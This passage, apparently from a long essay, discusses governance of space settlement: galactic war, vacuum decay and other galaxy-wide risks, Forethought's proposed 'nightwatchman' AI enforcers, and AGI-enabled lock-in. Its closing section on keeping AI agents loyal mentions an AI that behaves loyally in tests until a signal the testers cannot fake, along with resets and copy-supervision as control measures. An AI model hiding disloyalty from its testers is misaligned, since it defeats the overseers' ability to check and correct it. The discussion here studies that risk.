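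- **Projectiles** travelling near light speed can steer towards moving targets. They arrive after the light from their launch, however, and a defender only has to push them slightly off course, which takes far less energy than launching them.
- **Invasion ships** have to slow down, which makes them visible for thousands of years, and then fight an enemy with all its industry close at hand.

A defender who expects an attack would avoid planets and fixed structures around stars, and spread its population among billions of habitats on unpredictable paths. Wiblin concludes that an attacker would almost certainly use more resources than it could gain. The exception is an attacker that wants to destroy its enemy as an end in itself.

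These advantages grow with distance, so they are smallest between neighbouring stars, where Millidge thinks attack and defence are much more evenly matched. The table shows why. The middle column shows how old the attacker's information is when a laser beam arrives, and the last shows how much warning the defender gets if it sees the launch of a projectile travelling at nine tenths of light speed.

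| Distance | Age of the attacker's information | Warning of a projectile |
|---|---|---|
| 4.2 light-years | 8.4 years | About 6 months |
| 50 light-years | 100 years | About 6 years |
| 50,000 light-years | 100,000 years | About 5,600 years |
| 2.5 million light-years (the Andromeda galaxy) | 5 million years | About 280,000 years |

If a habitat changes its speed by one kilometre per second just after the attacker last sees it, it could be 17 light-years from its expected position after five million years. After 8.4 years, it would be off by less than twice the distance between Earth and the Sun. That is still enough to dodge a beam a few hundred kilometres wide, so moving habitats could survive even a nearby enemy. Planets could not dodge, and neither could the largest and most efficient structures for collecting starlight. Staying safe would therefore mean living in moving habitats and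 doing without those structures, and a young settlement with one town on one planet might not be able to do that.

Crawford and Baxter's warning about interplanetary war concerned the Solar System, where an attack takes months or years to arrive, but it also applies between star systems because every starship is a potential weapon. At a tenth of light speed, a thousand-tonne ship has as much kinetic energy as about 100,000 megatons of TNT, roughly 2,000 times the yield of the largest nuclear bomb ever tested. A much smaller impact could empty a sealed habitat of air.

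Defence dominance makes a star system hard to conquer, but an attacker could still kill the people living there. Torres is probably wrong to expect perpetual wars of conquest, since the gains would rarely justify them, but right that neighbours would have reason to fear a surprise attack. Weapons hidden on unpredictable orbits would reduce that danger by guaranteeing retaliation, though even between the nearest stars it would reach the attacker more than eight years after the attack was launched.

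### Outrunning the law

Independence also helps people who are fleeing justice. *Outrunning the Law* (2015), by Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, considers groups that flee, or expand, faster than any authority can enforce its laws.

Once both sides can travel at the highest practical speed, a patrol that leaves ten years after a fugitive ship will stay ten years behind it. The fugitives can also multiply. If they settle at an empty star and send out ten ships, and each new settlement does the same, the third round will launch a thousand ships. The authorities would have to stop every one of them to prevent an escape.

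Radio messages travel faster than any ship, so settled systems could be warned about the fugitives and turn them away, but nobody at an uninhabited star could stop them. The problem should therefore be worst while the galaxy is being settled, and ease once most stars have owners who can defend them. Even then, a group could leave the galaxy. In *Eternity in Six Hours* (2013), Armstrong and Sandberg calculated that about six hours of the Sun's energy output could power the launch of probes to every galaxy within reach.

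A government that blocks all departures traps the people it oppresses. If it lets everyone leave, torturers can go as well as dissidents, and it cannot control what any of them do once they settle.

### Burning the cosmic commons

Even without fighting, independent settlers may waste the resources they are competing for. The economist Robin Hanson described how in *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998). His argument relies on selection, so it does not depend on what most settlers want. Settlers who keep using their resources to build fast ships reach the next stars before those who would rather build cities and libraries. Their descendants do the same, and eventually the frontier consists mostly of people who behave this way.

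The table shows how the energy needed for a race across 50,000 light-years grows with speed. The energy column gives each ship's kinetic energy relative to that of a ship travelling at 90 per cent of light speed.

| Speed (share of light speed) | Energy needed | Travel time |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1 | 55,600 years |
| 99% | 4.7 | 50,500 years |
| 99.9% | 16.5 | 50,050 years |

Going from 99 to 99.9 per cent of light speed takes more than three times the energy and saves only about 450 years, but a settler who arrives 450 years before a rival might get the whole star system. If both rivals travel at the higher speed, neither gains a lead. They could agree to travel at 90 per cent of light speed, which would leave them in the same position relative to each other and use a fraction of the energy, but each would be tempted to break the agreement.

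The launch energy alone is not a serious loss. A thousand-tonne ship travelling at 99 per cent of light speed has about as much kinetic energy as the Sun gives off in 1/700 of a second. The waste becomes large only if competition makes settlers turn most of what they own into more ships, as Hanson fears.

Defence dominance makes this race worse by making first claims more valuable. Wiblin expects whoever takes a galaxy first to keep it, so a brief land grab would decide who owns it in the long term. Whether or not those borders last, the race should end when there is nothing left to claim, so the damage depends on how much the settlers have used up by then.

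### Suffering that outsiders cannot stop

Strong defences protect cruel governments too. Torres imagined planets turned into computers that simulate billions of conscious beings in agony, and thought that with enough independent societies, at least one would do it. Whether computer simulations can suffer is uncertain, but a ruler could also mistreat biological people. If star systems are much easier to defend than to attack, even a league of neighbours might be unable to rescue the victims.

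In *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering* (2011), Brian Tomasik writes that colonising space is more likely to increase total suffering than to reduce it, but he recommends working to make an expanding civilisation more humane instead of trying to stop the expansion. Ćirković calls Torres's account biased because it leaves out the happy lives that settlement would make possible. He adds that if humanity stayed on Earth and died out, wild animals would go on suffering there and perhaps on many other planets.

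That reply is relevant to whether settlement would be good overall, but the victims in one system gain nothing from happy lives in another. Someone who thinks large benefits elsewhere can outweigh their suffering might accept galactic anarchy, but someone who thinks certain cruelties are never acceptable would want a way to prevent them, even if they occurred in only one system in a million.

Outsiders could try to buy the victims' freedom. Wiblin suggests that a civilisation which objects to another's conduct might change it with fewer resources through negotiation or trade than through war. But outsiders would have trouble checking that the cruelty had stopped, and a reputation for paying might encourage other rulers to mistreat people in order to be paid. Negotiation would work better with a government that is indifferent to the suffering than with one that wants to cause it.

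### Disasters that spread from one system

The most serious objection to galactic anarchy concerns events that start in one place and spread everywhere. In 2025 Jordan Stone, a researcher at Imperial College London, argued that such galactic existential risks would probably doom a civilisation that had settled many stars. In a 2026 sequel, Stone singled out four. Vacuum decay would change the laws of physics in a bubble expanding at almost the speed of light. Self-replicating spacecraft could hunt down civilisations. An idea might be so harmful and contagious that it destroys the societies that encounter it. The fourth, faster-than-light travel, conflicts with known physics.

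Stone thinks disaster becomes inevitable if the actors in space meet three conditions:

- They are **powerful** enough to start such an event, on purpose or by accident.
- They are **divergent**, so they act independently and may want different things.
- They are **abundant**, so there are many of them in different places.

Galactic anarchy could easily meet all three conditions. Stone guesses that the most likely motive for destroying everything would be a wish to end terrible suffering somewhere in the galaxy. Cruelty that outsiders cannot stop might therefore lead someone to do it.

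The arithmetic is simple. If each of N systems has an independent chance p of triggering a disaster in a given century, the chance that at least one of them does is

1 − (1 − p)^N.

With a billion systems and a one-in-a-billion chance in each, this comes to 1 − 0.999999999^1,000,000,000, or about 63 per cent per century. The table gives the result for other values of p, assuming that p stays constant.

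| Chance per system per century | Chance that one of a billion systems triggers it in a century | In a million years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 million | 99.995% | Almost certain |
| 1 in a billion | 63% | Almost certain |
| 1 in 100 billion | 1% | Almost certain |
| 1 in 10 trillion | 0.01% | 63% |
| 1 in a quadrillion | 0.0001% | 1% |

These are the chances of someone starting a disaster, which could then take up to 100,000 years to cross the galaxy. The values of p are only illustrations, since nobody has data from which to estimate it. But the calculation shows that a safety standard suitable for one planet could be disastrous for a billion. Ćirković, for instance, endorses an "asteroid test", which accepts a man-made risk if it is smaller than the largest unavoidable natural one, traditionally about one in 100 million per year. If a billion systems each ran a risk just below that limit,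 together they would trigger about ten disasters a year.

Toby Ord weighs this effect against the protection that extra settlements provide. In his example, each planet has a 10 per cent chance per century of destroying itself and a one-in-a-million chance of destroying every planet. A civilisation on one planet therefore has about a 10 per cent chance of being destroyed each century. The risk is lowest with six planets, at about seven in a million. Beyond that, each further planet adds more risk than it removes, and with a million planets the risk reaches 63 per cent. The numbers are arbitrary, but the example shows how settlement could first make a civilisation safer and then put it in more danger.

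### Does physics allow a galactic disaster?

The sum matters only if such a disaster is possible. Stone puts the chance that galactic existential risks are real and could destroy a galactic civilisation at anywhere from 20 to 70 per cent, "depending on the day". Ćirković is more sceptical about weapons on this scale. He calculates that pulling the Milky Way's stars apart would take tens of millions of years and about 6 × 10^50 joules, the energy released if more than 3,000 stars like the Sun were converted entirely into energy. This is a good argument against a galactic bomb, but it does not apply to vacuum decay, in which the expanding bubble would supply its own energy.

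Vacuum decay is the best-studied example. Our vacuum, the state of space with no particles in it, may only be "metastable", meaning that it is stable against small disturbances but that a state of lower energy exists. Damon Binder's essay *Destroying the universe* (2026) compares this to a fizzy drink. Small gas bubbles dissolve again because their surface takes energy to maintain, but a bubble above a critical size grows. A large enough bubble of the lower-energy vacuum would also grow, expanding at nearly the speed of light, too fast for anyone to outrun, and destroying everything it reached with almost no warning.

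Stone, Saleh and colleagues (2025), in *The Probability of Vacuum Metastability and Artificial Vacuum Decay*, asked 105 physicists about this and received 20 replies. On average, the respondents gave a 45.6 per cent chance that our vacuum is metastable. They disagreed sharply over whether, if it is, arbitrarily advanced technology could trigger its decay. Eleven put the chance at zero, while five put it at 90 per cent or more. The paper reports an average of 18.8 per cent, although the answers it describes imply at least 25. Multiplying either figure by 45.6 per cent gives roughly a one-in-ten chance that a civilisation could cause vacuum decay, but this estimate is weak evidence because so few physicists replied and their answers varied so widely.

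Four of the sceptics argued that if anything could trigger decay, it would have happened naturally by now. Binder's analysis shows the limits of this argument. Cosmic rays have collided at energies far above those of any human accelerator without destroying the universe, which is good evidence that colliding two particles at such energies is safe. But an advanced civilisation might arrange many particles in a pattern that never occurs in nature, and cosmic ray collisions provide almost no evidence about whether that would be safe.

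Binder is about 90 per cent confident that our vacuum is metastable, but gives only a 25 per cent chance that an advanced civilisation could deliberately make it decay. One method would need less than a kilojoule of energy, about enough to lift a 100-kilogram person one metre, but the precision required is an obstacle. A vast number of Higgs bosons, short-lived particles linked to the field that gives other particles mass, would have to converge in step as a shrinking spherical shell. Another method would use tiny black holes, though Binder doubts that they can trigger decay. An accelerator built with existing methods would have to be almost as long as the radius of the Milky Way to make them.

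The energy needed to trigger decay affects the cumulative sum because N counts only actors that could cause a disaster. If decay requires the resources of a million stars, a billion independent systems add nothing to N until some of them join forces. If one laboratory could trigger it, N might be much larger than the number of systems, unless each government controls its laboratories well.

Uncertainty about physics also limits the overall risk. If there is a 25 per cent chance that anyone can trigger vacuum decay, and a 63 per cent chance that someone will do so within a century if it is possible, the combined risk for that century is about 16 per cent. Over a very long time, the risk approaches 25 per cent but never exceeds it. That is well below Stone's near-certain doom, but Binder still considers it high enough to make a completely hands-off approach to settling space unwise.

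Some disasters might be possible but survivable. In 2025 Stone expected offence to beat defence eventually, but by the 2026 sequel Stone had come to think that physics favours defence. That makes self-replicating spacecraft less of a threat, because well-prepared systems could probably destroy them unless the spacecraft first had time to multiply in unclaimed space. Distance is the only known defence against vacuum decay. In Binder's model, settlers who keep expanding at nearly the speed of light can stay ahead of the expanding bubbles of decay, but almost everyone who settled behind the frontier dies.

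### Shared values and shared mistakes

Advanced civilisations might also all decide not to take such risks, which Stone regards as one of the best reasons to be less worried. They would need to agree that nobody should do anything that might destroy the galaxy, but they could still disagree about religion and politics. Almost every society has a reason to accept that rule, since it would die too if the galaxy were destroyed.

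Widespread agreement may not be enough, however. If all but one in a million systems became perfectly safe, a civilisation of a billion systems would still have a thousand exceptions. If each of those had a 1 per cent chance per century of triggering a disaster, the chance of at least one disaster per century would be above 99.99 per cent. Accidents could also happen despite good intentions, unless everyone gave up the experiments that might cause them.

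The calculation also assumes that the systems' chances are independent. If all billion systems used identical software to decide which experiments to run, and that software had a one-in-a-billion chance of approving a fatal one, they would all approve it or all refuse. The total risk would then be one in a billion instead of 63 per cent. With a thousand groups of systems, each using its own software, the total risk would be about one in a million. The drawback is that a mistake in shared software could affect every system at once, even if it would otherwise have ruined only one.

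The risk might also fall over time as societies learn. If a billion systems start with a combined risk of 1 per cent per century and halve it every century, the chance of disaster over all future time is about 2 per cent. But this requires the systems to keep improving indefinitely and new settlements to be as careful as old ones, which nothing would guarantee under galactic anarchy.

Each of Stone's proposed solutions removes one of the three conditions. Capping the resources each system may control could keep them all too weak to cause a disaster. Giving every settlement similar values and software would reduce divergence. The number of powerful actors could stay low if people lived in virtual worlds with no access to the machinery outside, or left most stars to machines that only collect energy. Someone would still need to enforce each plan in every system, including those settled by people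 who had left to escape such rules.

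## Common rules enforced by the same guardian in every star system

Because a capital cannot enforce rules from light-years away, Forethought's nightwatchman essay (August 2026) sets out a plan of government in which every star system would have the same short code of rules and its own guardian to enforce it. Nobody would have to wait for a judgment or a fleet from another system.

The name comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick, whose "nightwatchman state" only enforces contracts, protects property and defends its people against attackers. Forethought's guardian would do less in some respects, since it would leave burglary and most other crimes to the local government.

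The idea appeared before the essay in a space governance supplement to the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (2026), a scenario in which the United States and China agree to avoid a reckless race and humanity delays superintelligence until 2040. The supplement briefly suggests putting a nightwatchman on every colonising probe to stop the new colony from seizing resources that belong to others. Forethought also credits Avi Parrack, who proposed something similar in an online comment. Parrack's enforcers might be provably safe, highly intelligent entities, narrow programs that each enforce one rule, or a mixture.

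### How the plan would work

Suppose settlers want to leave for an empty star 50 light-years away. Their probe may not depart without a guardian, or nightwatchman, on board. Forethought wants this rule in force before anyone launches a probe that could win a race for territory or start a galactic disaster. A guardian that left later might never catch the settlers, or might find them too strong to overpower.

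When the probe arrives, the nightwatchman has to gain and keep what Forethought calls a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to overcome any opposition in the system. This is easiest at the start, when the only factories are the ones the probe brought. As the settlement grows, the nightwatchman would watch its industry and any new superintelligence the settlers build. Each new superintelligence would have to share the nightwatchman's aims or lack the means to interfere with the nightwatchman.

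Under the code's three rules, settlers must respect property rights, must not do anything that could destroy the universe, and must not create astronomical amounts of suffering. To detect violations, the nightwatchman or a delegate it trusts would audit how people use computers and other resources. Settlers would decide everything else, including their constitution, their religion and how they bring up their children.

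When the settlers later build their own ship, the nightwatchman would let it leave only with another nightwatchman on board, so the nightwatchmen's control would spread with the settlements. The nightwatchman would also enforce any rules against racing, such as a speed limit, so that no settler could gain a lead by breaking them.

The nightwatchman could also enforce contracts between people in different systems, if they asked it to. In the trade between Earl on Earth and Andy in Andromeda, a nightwatchman in Andromeda could check Andy's computers every day and make him run the copies he had promised. Andy would then not benefit from cheating, however little he cared about the future. Earl would still have to trust that the nightwatchman was there and working, since he could see neither it nor Andy's computers.

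The other optional role, which Forethought marks "maybe", is to collect taxes and spend them on public goods such as research or defence against aliens. Because sending goods between stars takes so many resources, each nightwatchman would probably have to spend the money in its own system. The shared tax would solve the free-rider problem, since settlers in every system would know that the others were paying too. But a machine that decides how to spend a share of everyone's income is much closer to an ordinary government than one that only prevents disasters, and the settlers would have more reason to fight over what it does.

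### Federation, empire or neither

In a nightwatchman system, people in the Solar System write the code before the first probes leave, and the nightwatchmen enforce it. Later generations might be able to amend the code, but no settlement can withdraw from it, and emigrants will find the same code at every destination. Forethought quotes the investor Peter Thiel's hope that space offers "a limitless possibility for escape from world politics". Under this plan, settlers could escape Earth's politicians but would still be bound by the rules those politicians had agreed on.

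The arrangement resembles a federation. The nightwatchman has final authority over a few matters and the local government over the rest, and the code applies directly to individuals as well as to governments. The Solar System would have a nightwatchman too, so no society would rule the others the way the centre of an empire does.

But the settlements would have no common legislature to debate the code and no independent court to decide how far it extends. Suppose a settlement wants to build a giant laser to push cargo ships, and the nightwatchman classifies it as a weapon. The nightwatchman would decide both whether the code covered the laser and whether the settlers could build it. Federal high courts also rule on the limits of their own power, but elected politicians usually have some say in choosing the judges.

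As it stands, the plan is therefore closer to a charter with its own police force than to a federation or an empire. It would become more like a federation if the settlers could amend the code, and more like an empire if they could not.

This arrangement would probably count as a singleton in either case. The nightwatchmen would be too far apart to confer, but they would all follow one policy and could together defeat any challenge to it.

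### Other ways to enforce a common rule

Jordan Stone, whose work on galactic disasters partly motivates the nightwatchman, has considered several other kinds of enforcement. One would cap the resources each civilisation may control at a level too low to start a galactic disaster. The cap might be one star system or a million, depending on the physics. A single enforcer would have more resources than anyone else, so it could defeat whoever broke the limit. When there were no violations, it could use its resources for purposes people had agreed on beforehand.

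Such an enforcer would have to spread its forces out to respond quickly, but keep enough of them together to win. If its nearest base were 10 light-years from a violation and its ships travelled at half light speed, they would arrive 30 years after the violation began. Putting a base in every system would avoid the delay, but the enforcer would then look much like a network of nightwatchmen.

Several civilisations might also pool their resources to get around the cap. To prevent this, Stone's enforcer would probably oversee communications between them and draw their borders, which Stone sees as deeply in tension with free will. The enforcer could also become corrupt, or cause a galactic disaster itself.

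A cap works only against disasters that need a lot of energy or matter. It would not stop a dangerous idea from spreading. It might not stop vacuum decay either, if triggering it takes great precision but little energy.

Civilisations could instead enforce the cap themselves by joining forces against any member that exceeded it. They would all have reason to do so, to prevent disasters and to stop one power from dominating the rest. Stone doubts this would last, because a few civilisations could decide the limit was foolish and band together, and among billions that would probably happen often.

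Defence dominance makes this harder still. If conquest takes a hundred times the resources that defence does, and ten systems combine and put everything they have into defence, their neighbours would need the resources of a thousand systems to defeat them. The neighbours would also have to agree on a plan by slow messages while the ten continued to prepare.

Jacob Watts has suggested a gentler system, which Stone quotes with approval. Monitoring software built into every civilisation's infrastructure would check whether anyone was, for instance, trying to create a vacuum bubble, and would instantly delete everything irrelevant to that question. It would have little power of its own, but it could warn others, perhaps long before the builders finished the dangerous equipment.

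This separates detection from force, whereas the nightwatchman combines them. A faulty monitor could miss a threat or raise a false alarm, but it could not conquer the people it was watching. The weakness is that someone else has to respond to the alarm. Local police can close a rogue laboratory, but if the government owns it, the nearest outside help might be 5 light-years away. Help travelling at half light speed would arrive 15 years after the alarm, because the signal takes 5 years to reach it. Monitors alone would therefore be enough only against projects that take decades to complete. Watts expects some forceful enforcement alongside the monitors, and wants it to be fairer than today's centralised systems.

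### How much the nightwatchman would need to see

Forethought accepts that surveillance would probably have to be extensive and that some people would value the future less because of it. The nightwatchman must detect attempts to build superweapons, launch ships or disable the nightwatchman itself. That might mean watching every large industrial site in the system.

Whether the nightwatchman would also have to watch every person depends on physics. If launching a fast probe or starting vacuum decay requires an enormous factory, it could watch only those factories. If someone could start vacuum decay in a basement, it would have to monitor homes too. Forethought compares such surveillance to Nick Bostrom's "freedom tags", devices with cameras and microphones that everyone would have to wear, and hopes that monitoring large-scale technology will be enough.

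The ban on astronomical suffering might be the most intrusive part of the code. To look for simulated torture, a nightwatchman would have to know what large computers are running, and some of the programs might be people. An audit of a town's computers invades a biological settler's privacy, but for a digital settler it could mean that the nightwatchman reads her thoughts. The nightwatchman might limit the problem by inspecting only facilities big enough to hold billions of minds, but a city of digital people would also be that big.

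Forethought's main reply is that the nightwatchman should look only for the gravest harms, and look harder for some than for others. Checks for vacuum decay would have to be extremely strict, while tax inspections could be lax because a few people avoiding galactic taxes would not threaten the universe. The essay also points to "structured transparency", a set of methods that let an inspector learn one fact without seeing everything else. For example, a scanner at a factory gate might report only whether a shipment contained forbidden equipment and keep no record of the rest.

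Switching the nightwatchmen off at some distant date would limit the surveillance too, but it would also end the protection against suffering.

Forethought agrees that nobody should trust a present-day government with this much power, because tools for finding terrorists can also find dissidents. The same objection applies to the nightwatchman unless its builders can ensure it never uses what it sees for anything else.

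### One design or many

Forethought says that the nightwatchmen would have to enforce the code with "100% reliability". In a footnote, it defines this as reliable enough that the expected number of failures, across every civilisation and the whole future, is far below one. That is still a very high standard. A billion systems lasting 10 billion years add up to 10^17 system-centuries. To keep the expected number of failures at or below 0.01, the chance of failure in each system would have to be no more than 10^-19 per century.

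For comparison, aviation regulators try to keep each kind of catastrophic failure on an airliner below about one in a billion flight hours. A machine that met this standard and ran continuously would have roughly a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing in a century. The nightwatchman would have to be nearly 10^16 times more reliable. In practice, it could be somewhat less reliable than that, because a failure would matter only if someone broke the code before the nightwatchman recovered.

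Forethought hopes that backups, error correction and mathematically verified software could get this close to perfection. Backups protect very well against random damage. If seven independent computers each had a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing in a century, the chance of all seven failing in the same century would be 10^-21, even without repairs. But backups would not help with a design mistake, because all seven computers would contain it.

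If the nightwatchmen were identical, every star system's nightwatchman would have any such mistake. Forethought considers using different designs in different systems to enforce the same code, but notes that each extra design adds another chance of error. If each design has an independent 1 per cent chance of a serious flaw, the chance that at least one of n designs is flawed is 1 − 0.99^n.

| Number of designs | Chance that at least one is flawed | Chance that all are flawed |
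|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 10% | 1 in 10^20 |
| 100 | 63% | 1 in 10^200 |
| 1,000 | 99.996% | 1 in 10^2,000 |

In every row, an average of 1 per cent of star systems have a flawed nightwatchman. Using more designs makes it almost impossible that every system will fail, but likely that some will.

Whether one nightwatchman design or many is safer depends on whether the damage from a flaw spreads. If a flawed nightwatchman might enslave the people it guards, many designs are safer. A single design carries a 1 per cent chance that everyone everywhere is enslaved, while with a hundred designs about one system in a hundred would probably be enslaved and the rest would survive. But if a flawed nightwatchman might let its settlers start vacuum decay, one design is much safer, because a single failure could kill everyone. A hundred designs would be as safe as one against that danger only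 if each had about a one-in-10,000 chance of a flaw.

The builders could also put several designs in the same system. If three different nightwatchmen guarded each star and acted by majority vote, the code would fail only if at least two were flawed. If each has the same 1 per cent chance of being flawed, the chance of this is about 0.03 per cent, however many systems use the same three designs. This protects against both kinds of danger better than a single design does.

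The drawback of having three nightwatchmen is that none could be unchallengeable, because any two would have to be able to overpower the third. A fight between superintelligences might be dangerous for everyone nearby. The designs would not be fully independent either. If the same engineers had a 0.5 per cent chance of making the same mistake in all three, the total risk could not fall below 0.5 per cent.

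### A bad code, fixed too early

The nightwatchmen might work perfectly but enforce a bad code. Forethought calls the plan a lock-in event and considers it fortunate that no past government could make its laws permanent. If the code covers too much and people can't easily change it, it could stop moral and social progress. If it covers too little, people will find ways around it. For example, a cruel ruler might respond to a ban on simulating more than a million suffering minds at once by running many simulations of 900,000 minds each.

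Forethought replies that people should decide on the code only after long reflection, and that its plan locks in less than the alternatives do. One alternative is to fill the universe with hedonium, which would end diversity. Another is to have a very wise AI make every important decision in each system, which would end self-government. The comparison is fair, but it leaves out galactic anarchy, which locks in fewer rules than any of these plans. The nightwatchman's advantage over anarchy therefore depends entirely on how likely the disasters are.

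Some of the code would also be hard to write. The supplement to *AI 2040* says that working out the exact limits of a ban on torture or slavery might require considerable thought by an advanced superintelligence. If so, the first nightwatchmen would need either a human-written definition, which might be badly wrong, or the freedom to interpret one for themselves.

The property rule may be the most contentious of the three, though it looks the simplest. An order to respect property doesn't settle who should own what, so a perfect guardian would protect an unfair distribution as faithfully as a fair one. The essay *contra ai 2040 on permanent inequality* raises this problem about the *AI 2040* scenario. In the scenario's epilogue, people receive claims to resources in space and may sell them, so the rich can buy up other people's galaxies. The essay compares this to Russia after the Soviet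 Union, where citizens received shares in state companies and mostly sold them cheaply, and a few people took control within a decade.

The stakes might be greater than in Russia. The critic argues that usable energy determines how long a digital person can live, so someone who owns a thousand galaxies could live about a thousand times longer than someone who owns one. Both would live extremely long lives, but the gap would reflect how rich their families were when advanced AI arrived.

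The critic's remedies include banning the sale of these claims and allocating only the nearest thousand light-years at first. Each further shell would be allocated later, by a process that people could improve between rounds. The first shell contains very roughly one in ten thousand of the Milky Way's stars, so nearly everything would still be open to later decisions. The supplement to *AI 2040* discusses a similar scheme, which would distribute 10 per cent of resources immediately, another 10 per cent after a century and another 10 per cent after a millennium. A commenter on the essay objected that people could copy themselves to collect more shares, but the critic would count all copies of a person as one claimant.

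Staged allocation would work well with nightwatchmen, because someone has to keep settlers out of the stars that haven't been allocated yet, and the nightwatchmen could do it. Allocating in stages would also limit the harm from an early mistake in the property rules. The rest of the code could be tested too, by having people live under nightwatchmen in the Solar System first, where they could still discuss how it was going within hours.

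A narrow code would also leave many victims unprotected. If a tyrant threatened to cut off a million people's air, the nightwatchman would leave him alone because the suffering he caused would not be astronomical. It might even protect him. Neighbours who sent a fleet to free his subjects would be trying to take over someone else's system, and their own nightwatchman might stop the ships from leaving. Adding individual rights to the code would help, but the nightwatchman would then have to judge prisons, schools and families, and its remit would no longer be narrow.

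### Can anyone guarantee a narrow remit?

Forethought says it would probably oppose its own plan without strong guarantees that the nightwatchman would enforce only the narrow code. It expects that people will eventually be able to build provably secure AI systems with precisely specified tasks.

A proof of that kind would require an exact statement of what the nightwatchman must not do. Programmers can state "never crash with a memory error" exactly, but nobody has done the same for "never use power beyond the code", because that rule depends on what counts as a weapon, property or suffering. The nightwatchman would also have to apply those words to inventions its builders never imagined.

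The builders would have to control a machine more capable than everyone it guards, and the AI Futures Project thinks AI companies have no adequate plan for controlling superintelligence. There may still be time to find one, since no one is close to launching a probe that could settle another star, but the plan would have to work before the first launch.

Parrack's narrow programs would be easier to verify. Engineers might already be able to prove that a simple lock will keep a ship's engine from starting without the right digital signature. But the lock would not stop settlers from building a second ship that has no lock. Preventing that would require a machine that can search the whole star system, recognise an unfamiliar engine and overpower its builders, and nobody yet knows how to prove that such a machine would do nothing else.

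## How a single powerful intelligence could make one structure permanent

No government has yet made its laws permanent, because every government has relied on people, who die, change their minds and lose wars. In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as a human, could change this. They reason that machines could store a set of values without loss, AI agents could keep pursuing those values for millions of years, and an already dominant institution could stop anyone from overthrowing it. They claim that this will become feasible, but not that anyone will do it.

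### Why governments fall

The same essay lists four main reasons why governments have not lasted.

| Cause | Example | What could remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Invasion or outside influence | Spanish conquistadors and their local allies overthrew the Aztec empire after about a century | A world government, or defences that no outsider can overcome |
| Succession | New leaders changed the ideology of the communist Soviet Union and China | Rulers or machines that do not age |
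| New technology | The printing press helped Protestantism to spread | A lead too large for any invention to close, or nothing important left to invent |
| Revolt | Soldiers join a coup or let it succeed | Loyal machines that do the soldiers' work |

The evidence on succession is mixed. The economist Bryan Caplan thinks succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and China, but Anders Sandberg has calculated that without ageing the average dictator would hold power only about four years longer. Both could be right. Most dictators fall for other reasons before they grow old, so an emperor who did not age would still need protection from his generals. But when a regime does outlive its founder, it often changes under the next leader.

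AI might give a ruler reliably loyal subordinates. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence*, MacAskill imagines that Stalin had copied his own mind, or an AI that closely imitated him, and filled the Politburo, the police and the army with the copies. Nobody the regime depended on would then have had a reason to betray it. People outside the regime could still have rebelled, but to succeed they would have had to defeat its whole army.

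Holden Karnofsky, in *Weak point in "most important century"*, adds that rulers have never been able to see everything in their territory, and that droughts and shortages have upset their plans. Better technology would reduce both problems. He also notes that most modern governments want to improve people's lives rather than keep everything as it is. If technology eventually leaves little to improve, even an elected government might decide to make the existing order permanent.

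### Storing values without loss

The Bible has influenced people for centuries because scribes and printers could copy it, but nobody can ask the people who wrote it what they would think of genetic engineering. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman expect future institutions to store whole minds instead of texts. These might be emulations of human brains, or AI systems that had spent years discussing unusual cases with the founders. When a new question came up, the institution could start a stored mind and ask it.

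Such a mind would take up little room. Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*, estimate that a record of the connections in one human brain would take about 100 terabytes. A gram of diamond, with two kinds of carbon atom serving as ones and zeros, could in principle hold about 60 million such records. The self-copying colonising machine they model weighs 30 grams, so even the smallest probe could carry a record of the brain of every founder of a constitution.

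Over a million years, small hardware faults would corrupt an unprotected file or program. The simplest protection is to run each step of a calculation on several machines and pass on the answer that most of them give. If n machines fail independently, the chance that the majority is wrong at any one step is roughly e^(−kn), where k is larger for more reliable machines. Over w steps, the expected number of errors is about w·e^(−kn). To keep this at some small value ε, the institution needs

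n = ln(w/ε)/k

machines. The total number of operations is w × n, so it grows only in proportion to w log w.

For example, suppose that each machine makes an error once in a thousand steps and that the votes are always counted correctly. To keep the chance of any error in the calculation below 1 per cent, a calculation of 10^12 steps needs 11 machines, one of 10^24 steps needs 21, and one of 10^48 steps needs 41. Squaring the number of steps only about doubles the number of machines. The mathematician John von Neumann did the early work on this problem in the 1950s, and later methods are more efficient.

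The method works only if the data are discrete, as in ordinary digital computers, and if the errors are independent. A meteor that hits a building destroys every copy in it, so the institution would also keep copies in many places and replace any it lost.

### Keeping agents loyal

Error correction ensures that a program runs as written, but a program that learns can change its goals even when every calculation is correct. Human values change with hunger, age, social pressure and new arguments. The designers of an AI could leave out the first three, but they could not stop it from learning and still expect it to govern well. They could protect its goals if these were stored in a separate file, but human values seem to be spread across many habits and intuitions, and an AI's might be too. Its concepts could also shift. An AI told to protect "citizens" might not know what to do once people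 could merge their minds or split into a thousand copies.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest several ways to limit this drift:

- **Resets.** The institution returns an AI to an earlier, well-tested state whenever its job does not require a long memory. For important decisions it starts a fresh copy of the original, which has had no time to drift. MacAskill compares this to asking James Madison and Alexander Hamilton what the US Constitution means instead of relying on today's Supreme Court.
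- **Supervision.** An AI that has to study a subject for years works under copies that have studied it much less. They may not be able to follow all of its work, but they can block anything obviously dangerous.
- **Majority votes.** Several copies hear the same case with the evidence in different orders, and the institution follows the majority.

Voting among copies works well against random drift. If each copy has an independent 1 per cent chance of having drifted, the chance that most copies on a panel of nine have drifted is about one in 80 million. Voting would not help if all nine changed their minds after hearing the same persuasive argument. The institution would then have to rely on copies that had not heard it. It could give them a fair summary of the panel's new view and ask whether the panel had broken a rule the founders never wanted broken.

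The institution could also test an AI in thousands of simulated crises and still miss its disloyalty, because the AI might behave loyally until it received a signal that the testers could not fake, such as the factors of an enormous number. The institution would therefore also need to read the AI's internal calculations, which nobody can yet do reliably for a whole large model.

A very cautious institution could refuse to consider any argument that might change its values. It could ban philosophy and, in the extreme, all new technology, so that it never faced a situation its founders had not foreseen. This would make its values more stable, but it would also preserve every mistake in them. The essay acknowledges that the resets might also be a moral disaster if the AI systems are conscious, because the institution would keep erasing the memories of beings who might not want to lose them.

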